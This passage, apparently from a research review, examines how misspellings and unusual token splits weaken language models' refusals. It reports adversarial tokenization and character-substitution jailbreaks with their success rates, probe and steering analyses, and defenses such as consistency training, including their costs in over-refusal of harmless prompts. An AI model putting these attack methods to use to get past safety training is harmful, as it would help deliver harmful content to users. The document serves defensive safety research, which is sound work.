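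The effect is far from universal. It did not meet the researchers' criteria in Qwen2.5 14B, in similar-sized models from Google and Mistral, or in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model when they used a different mathematics dataset. Where it did occur, they could largely prevent it. They measured how far training moved each internal vector along a direction that separates refusal from compliance, and penalized the square of that movement:

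loss = ordinary training loss + 0.5 × average of (movement along the safety direction)²

With the penalty applied to selected layers, the two models fulfilled 10.0% and 11.3% of harmful requests, no more than before the reasoning training. Their scores on graduate-level science questions ended 2 to 4 points lower than they started.

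## How much of the failure comes from tokenization?

When researchers split a harmful request into unusual tokens, some models stop refusing it even though the characters haven't changed. Tokenization alone can therefore make refusal fail. Its contribution to failures on misspelled requests is harder to measure, because a typo changes both the letters and the tokens.

### Same text, different tokens

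Retokenization, which splits the same text into different tokens, is the cleanest test of tokenization's effect. A typo changes the tokens too, but it can also remove a cue that the model relies on or change what the request means. Because retokenization leaves the text unchanged, any difference in the model's reply must come from the tokens.

Even a short word allows many splits. "Planet" has five gaps between its letters, and each gap may or may not hold a token boundary, which gives up to

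2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2⁵ = 32

segmentations. They run from "planet" as one token, through "plan·et" and "pl·an·et", to "p·l·a·n·e·t". The real number is usually smaller, because every piece has to be in the tokenizer's vocabulary. A word of n letters has up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ segmentations, so "revolution", the example that Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) use in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, has up to 512.

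Models learn to treat different splits of a text as similar, but not identical. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, gave OLMo 2 7B programming problems in canonical and random splits at each stage of pretraining and compared the residual-stream vectors at the last token. The difference between the vectors shrank as training went on but never disappeared. It grew in the final layer, but that may come from rescaling, which is the only step between that layer's vector and the one before it.

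Zheng and colleagues tested their idea that models treat oddly split words as misspellings. When they gave Llama 3.1 8B single words in unusual tokens, it repeated them correctly 92.0% of the time. They then paired a misspelled word with a correctly spelled one split in an unusual way, and the model picked out the misspelled word only 55.8% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If the model can't tell the two apart, retokenizing a word may reproduce at least part of a typo's effect.

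### Refusal under random and searched splits

Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (*Adversarial Tokenization*, 2025) showed that changing only the tokenization of a harmful request can change whether a model refuses it. Wolf and colleagues measured the effect in more detail and looked for its cause inside the model.

Their main experiments used OLMo 2 7B and 200 harmful requests. Some splits were random, and others came from a search for splits that weaken refusal. They also tested ordinary misspellings by replacing eight random characters in each request. They used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to judge the replies.

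| Form of the request | Replies judged unsafe (%) |
|---|---|
| Canonical tokens | 0.0 |
| Eight random character substitutions | 19.5 |
| Random splits that add 21 to 40 tokens | 22.8 |
| Searched splits | 40.0 |

Random splitting weakened refusal about as much as random misspelling did, so the splits don't need to be carefully chosen. But this doesn't show that tokenization causes the failures on misspelled text. Wolf and colleagues did not make the two kinds of noise add the same number of tokens, and the 21 to 40 added by splitting are a lot for a short request. If eight substitutions add fewer tokens than that, the changed letters must also contribute to the failures.

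The unsafe rates also overstate harmful compliance. A person checked 56 replies that Llama Guard had marked as unsafe and found that 39 were harmful compliance, 9 did not address the request, 7 were refusals and 1 was degenerate text. If the same share of unsafe replies (70%) were harmful compliance here, the rate would be about 16% for random splits and 28% for searched ones. This correction is rough because the checked replies came from an earlier version of the experiment and only one person labeled them. A second automatic judge gave lower rates than Llama Guard in every comparison.

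OLMo 2 may be unusually easy to disturb. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, it kept 73.1% of its normal performance on randomly split text, the lowest of three models. Splits found by search also produced unsafe replies in two smaller models, to 32.0% of requests in Llama 3.2 3B and 38.5% in Gemma 3 4B. The rate of unsafe replies for random splits comes only from OLMo 2.

### What happens to the refusal signal

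Wolf and colleagues trained two linear probes to find out what the splits change. They used canonical tokens only and took the vectors at the last token of the prompt, where earlier work had found the tendency to refuse. The *refusal probe* separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the *topic probe* sorts harmful requests into six subjects, such as fraud or misinformation. The researchers then applied both probes, without retraining, to 63 other harmful requests.

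| Tokens | Refusal probe correct (%) | Topic probe correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100.0 | 76.2 |
| Random splits, same number of added tokens as the searched ones | 60.3 | 57.1 |
| Searched splits | 31.7 | 58.7 |

When the splits were chosen by search, the refusal probe labelled 68% of the harmful requests as harmless. The topic probe did no worse than under random splits of the same depth, and it stayed well above the 35% accuracy of always guessing the most common topic. The search had therefore weakened the refusal signal without damaging the topic information more than random splits did.

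That separation is much less clear for random splits, which are closer to ordinary typos. Random splits lowered the performance of both probes, and the topic probe lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. Some of this drop may come from moved vectors rather than lost information, since a probe fitted to canonical text can fail when the vectors move, as David and colleagues found for probes on text with typos. Still, the results for random splits are consistent with a model that both understands the request less well and refuses it less.

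The rest of the refusal mechanism seems to still work. Wolf and colleagues took the 80 requests that had produced unsafe replies under searched splits and added the refusal direction to the residual stream while the model answered. The model refused 78.7% of them, and the unsafe rate fell to 5.0%. Adding a random direction of the same length instead gave an unsafe rate of 92.5%. The later layers could still produce a refusal, but the retokenized request did not supply the signal that normally triggers one.

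Bin Safi's experiment with copied vectors supported the same conclusion for respelled requests. In a control test, however, the direction also made OLMo 2 refuse 55.0% of harmless prompts. So the intervention shows that the refusal mechanism still works, but not whether the model recognized the harm in the retokenized request.

### Why one split can matter more than ten others

The damage depends heavily on where the splits fall. Wolf and colleagues took 20 harmless sentences, split one token at a time in every possible place (526 in all), and measured how much each split changed the probability of a chosen continuation. They used the pretrained version of OLMo 2 7B, before any fine-tuning. The measure was

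change = −log P(continuation | split text) + log P(continuation | canonical text)

A positive change means the split made the continuation less likely. The median change was 0.11, a fall in probability of about 10%, and 39% of the splits made the continuation more likely. The largest change, 4.02, came from splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" in "The river had carved a deep canyon over", which made the continuation about 56 times less likely. Among the splits that made the continuation less likely, the tenth with the largest changes accounted for a third of the total change.

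They also added up to 20 splits, one at a time, along 50 random paths for each of 16 sentences. The continuation became less likely in every sentence as the splits accumulated, but at very different rates. A trend common to all the sentences accounted for 36% of the variation in the results, differences between sentences for 43%, and the path the splits took for only 21%.

These sentences were unrelated to refusal. But if typos affect refusal in a similarly uneven way, whether a typo removes the refusal might depend on which word it is in, and the same amount of noise would affect some requests much more than others. Maddula's results with look-alike letters had that pattern, with changes in both directions.

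### Retokenizing the prompt but not the reply

If models fail on unusual splits because they have only seen canonical ones, the obvious remedy is to train them on other splits. Wolf and colleagues prove that retokenizing the prompt doesn't change the best result training can achieve, but retokenizing the reply makes it worse.

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct tokens. For a reply, it has two parts:

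−log P(tokens) = −log P(text) − log P(split | text)

With canonical replies, the model can learn that each text has one split, so the last term can fall to zero. With random splits, the model has to guess which one it will see, and nothing in the text can help it. On average, the last term can't fall below the *entropy* H of the splits, a measure of how unpredictable they are:

lowest loss with retokenized replies = ordinary lowest loss + H(split | text)

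If all 32 splits of "planet" are valid and equally likely, the entropy of the split is log₂ 32 = 5 bits. This adds 5 bits to even a perfect model's expected loss each time it has to write the word.

A retokenized prompt carries no such penalty. The right reply depends only on what the prompt says, and every split of the prompt contains the same text. The model doesn't have to predict the split either, because it reads the prompt rather than writing it. Therefore

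lowest loss with retokenized prompts = ordinary lowest loss

Training on canonical tokenization teaches a model how to respond to only one way of splitting each prompt into tokens, and doesn't determine how it responds to the others. Training on retokenized prompts teaches it how to respond to other splits without contradicting what it has already learned.

In practice, training on retokenized replies makes models write non-canonical tokens. StochasTok, an existing method, splits tokens at random in both the prompt and the reply. When Wolf and colleagues trained OLMo 2 on their most heavily split StochasTok data, unsafe replies under searched splits fell to 4.5%. But 42% of the tokens the model then wrote were non-canonical, and at a lower setting that share was 92%. Models trained on retokenized prompts alone wrote fewer than one non-canonical token in a thousand.

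### Consistency training across splits

The training method that Wolf and colleagues propose is a form of consistency training, which other researchers had used against role play and similar disguises. A frozen copy of the original model reads each request in canonical tokens. The model in training reads the same request in eight random splits, which contain 3.6 times as many tokens on average. Training then reduces the difference d between the two models' behaviour, using the canonical version and the two splits with the largest differences:

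loss = [d(canonical) + d(worst split) + d(second-worst split)] / 3

The canonical term discourages the model from changing its behaviour on ordinary text. Using only the two worst splits took less computation than averaging over all eight and gave about the same protection.

In *output training*, d is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token, added up over a reply that the frozen copy has written. In *internal training*, d compares the residual-stream vectors at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers:

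d = average of ‖h(split prompt) − h₀(canonical prompt)‖² / ‖h₀(canonical prompt)‖²

The training data mixed ordinary instructions with 320 harmful requests, which made up a little over a quarter of the prompts the model saw.

The table compares these methods on OLMo 2 7B. Wolf and colleagues ran a new search against each trained model instead of testing it only on splits that had worked on the original. "Usual reply" means the model always produced its most likely next token, and "random sampling" means it picked each token partly by chance. The last column covers 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

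| Training | Unsafe, usual reply (%) | Unsafe, random sampling (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 45.8 | 6.5 |
| On its own replies, canonical prompts only | 32.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 |
| StochasTok, light splitting of prompts and replies | 20.5 | 33.6 | 10.8 |
| Example replies, retokenized prompts | 2.0 | 6.2 | 23.5 |
| Output training | 2.0 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Internal training | 3.8 | 3.3 | 6.4 |

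Every method that used heavily retokenized prompts cut the unsafe rate by about 90% or more. Training on example replies was as effective as consistency training, but the trained model refused more harmless prompts in this run (9.2% and 11.0% in two others) and lost more general ability. The splitting also had to be heavy, since output training left the unsafe rate at 16.5% when the random splits added only 28% more tokens.

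### The need for harmful requests

The training hardly works unless it includes harmful requests. Output training on harmless prompts alone left 31.5% of replies unsafe, even though it moved the final-layer vectors for retokenized harmful requests about three quarters of the way toward those of their canonical versions. It raised the refusal probe's score under searched splits only from 31.7% to 33.3%. When the training data included harmful requests, the probe scored 92.1% after output training and 98.4% after internal training.

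A model can thus learn to read unusual splits almost as well as ordinary ones and still not refuse harmful requests. This is some of the most direct evidence that better reading alone does not restore refusal. It fits mismatched generalization well, since the model's general ability to handle odd tokens improved but its refusals did not.

Training only on harmful requests makes the model refuse too many harmless ones, much as in the experiments on refusal triggers. The model refused 46.5% of ordinary instructions and 61.4% of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

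More splits per prompt can't make up for having fewer prompts either, at least for output training. Wolf and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on only an eighth of the prompts. With the same number of splits per prompt, unsafe replies under random sampling rose from 2.2% to 6.0%. With eight times as many splits per prompt, the rate rose to 20.6% and the model's mathematics scores fell further. The number of prompts barely affected a version of internal training that also compared vectors along the reply. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

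### Does the protection carry over to misspellings?

If typos weaken refusal partly by producing unfamiliar tokens, training on retokenized prompts should also help with typos, and it did. Before training, eight random character substitutions produced unsafe replies to 19.5% of harmful requests. The rate fell to 0.0% after output training and 1.0% after internal training, though neither model was trained on altered characters. The models did not become much more cautious in general. They did not refuse misspelled ordinary instructions more often than before, but output training raised refusals of misspelled prompts that only sound dangerous by 6.4 percentage points.

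The table compares this with other ways of changing a request. Each figure is the percentage of replies from OLMo 2 7B that Llama Guard judged unsafe.

| Change to the request | No training | Output training | Internal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight random character substitutions | 19.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Character substitutions chosen to weaken refusal | 50.0 | 41.6 | 46.7 |
| Added text chosen to weaken refusal | 65.5 | 81.6 | 45.5 |

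The training did little against deliberately chosen character changes on this model, and output training made added text more effective. On Llama 3.2 3B, output training lowered the rate of unsafe replies to chosen character changes from 48.0% to 17.0%, so the results also vary by model. Internal training was the only method that reduced unsafe replies for both searched splits and added text in all three models.

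This is good evidence that random misspelling and retokenization exploit a related weakness, but it doesn't prove that misspelled requests get through because of their new token boundaries. Training on splits may have taught the model something broader, such as to judge a request by its meaning when the tokens look strange. The weak results for chosen character changes also suggest that altered letters can defeat refusal in ways that this training doesn't cover.

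Harmful examples mattered here too. After output training on harmless prompts alone, the unsafe rate on misspelled requests was 26.5%, higher than with no training.

### The cost in accuracy

All the trained models lost some of their abilities. The proof that retokenized prompts leave the best possible loss unchanged doesn't guarantee that real training preserves those abilities. The table gives the change in scores, in percentage points, on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and following instructions (IFEval).

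| Model and training | Knowledge | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, canonical prompts only | −2.0 | −4.2 | −6.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B, output training | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B, internal training | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, output training | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, internal training | −29.3 | −2.4 | −18.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B, output training | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |
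| Gemma 3 4B, internal training | −9.5 | −54.1 | −44.0 |

On OLMo 2, training on canonical prompts alone reduced performance about as much as output training did, so most of the loss may come from further fine-tuning of any kind rather than from the unusual splits. There is no such comparison for the two smaller models, and some of their trained versions lost too much performance for practical use. Output training also raised Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound dangerous from 6% to 19%.

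### Random splits during training

Other work supports the idea that fine-tuning on canonical tokens alone leaves models fragile, though it measures accuracy rather than refusal. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters on questions about the letters in words. After fine-tuning on canonical tokens alone, the model answered 94.0% of questions correctly in canonical tokens and 64.2% in random splits. One version whose fine-tuning data included random splits scored 96.2% on canonical tokens and 95.6% on random splits.

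The gap was wider for splits chosen to produce wrong answers. Accuracy fell to 6.1% after canonical fine-tuning but only to 69.6% after the best of the random methods. That method drew evenly from all splits with a given number of extra tokens, whereas StochasTok favours some splits and can't produce others. Both the number of splits and how evenly they cover the possible range seem to matter.

Training on random splits helped much more during fine-tuning than during pretraining. A very small model that Steger and colleagues pretrained on random splits was only slightly more robust after ordinary fine-tuning. Even without retraining, adding ten randomly split solved examples to the prompt raised a larger Llama model's accuracy on randomly split questions from 70.3% to about 81%.

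Fine-tuning on clean, canonical text can also make refusal more fragile. When Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 on ordinary harmless instructions, the rate of unsafe replies under searched splits rose from 40.0% to 50.0%. With deep retokenization of the same instructions, it fell to 33.0%.

These results make it harder to separate two explanations for lost refusals, tokenization and the limited range of safety training. A model that refuses only when a request arrives in familiar tokens has both problems. Wolf and colleagues describe retokenization as an especially clean case of mismatched generalization. The two explanations suggest different remedies, since developers could either change how the model splits text or keep the tokenizer and train on more kinds of split.

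### Languages other than English

Models handle unusual token splits worse in languages other than English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested three models on six question sets in 27 languages. The table gives the average loss as a percentage of each model's normal score.

| Model | Random splits | One character per token |
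|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4 | 16.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9 | 20.9 |

Retokenized text usually contains more tokens, so the models might simply struggle with longer inputs. Ghosh and Jyothi checked this by repeating one test with splits whose length was within 5% of the canonical version, and most of the loss remained. The position of the boundaries therefore matters apart from length, so counting added tokens only partly measures how much a typo disturbs a model.

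They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on English questions, each tokenized in up to 30 different ways. In the best version, average accuracy across languages rose from 78.3% to 81.8% on canonical text and from 71.8% to 74.8% on random splits, so the gap between them stayed about the same. Training on 30 identical canonical copies of each question raised the scores to 81.2% and 73.7%, so most of the benefit came from extra training rather than varied splits.

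None of these tests measured refusal, but they suggest that tokenization harms comprehension more in some languages than English results imply. A model might therefore not understand a respelled request in those languages.

### Separating letters from tokens

David and colleagues found that typos rotate a model's internal vectors even when they leave the number of tokens unchanged, so splitting words into more tokens can't be the whole explanation.

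Jain and colleagues compared typos with retokenization more directly by giving OLMo 2 7B many altered versions of the same programming problems. They counted a problem as solved if at least one version led to a correct program. The model solved more problems with typos than with retokenization, however many versions it received. They argue that if typos acted only by changing the token boundaries, the two results should have been much closer, so a substantial part of the effect must come from the altered text. This evidence is only suggestive, because the retokenized prompts also contained more tokens than the misspelled ones.

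A similar comparison for refusal would answer the question of this section more directly. Researchers could pair each misspelled request with a correctly spelled version that has the same number of tokens, broken in the same words. The share of the failure due to tokenization would then be roughly

(refusal on canonical text − refusal on matched splits) / (refusal on canonical text − refusal on misspelled text)

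A result near 1 would mean that the new token boundaries account for nearly all of the lost refusals, and a result near 0 would mean that the changed letters do. The OLMo 2 figures can't be used in this formula because the random splits were not matched to the misspellings.

Models that read text one byte at a time would provide another test, because they have no multi-letter tokens for a typo to break. If they also stopped refusing misspelled requests, fragmentation could not be necessary for the failure. No one appears to have published tests of refusal on such models. A fair comparison would need models that differ only in their tokenizers, like the fourteen that Altıntaş and colleagues trained, with the same safety fine-tuning added to each. Otherwise a difference in refusal could come from the training data or from how well each model reads.
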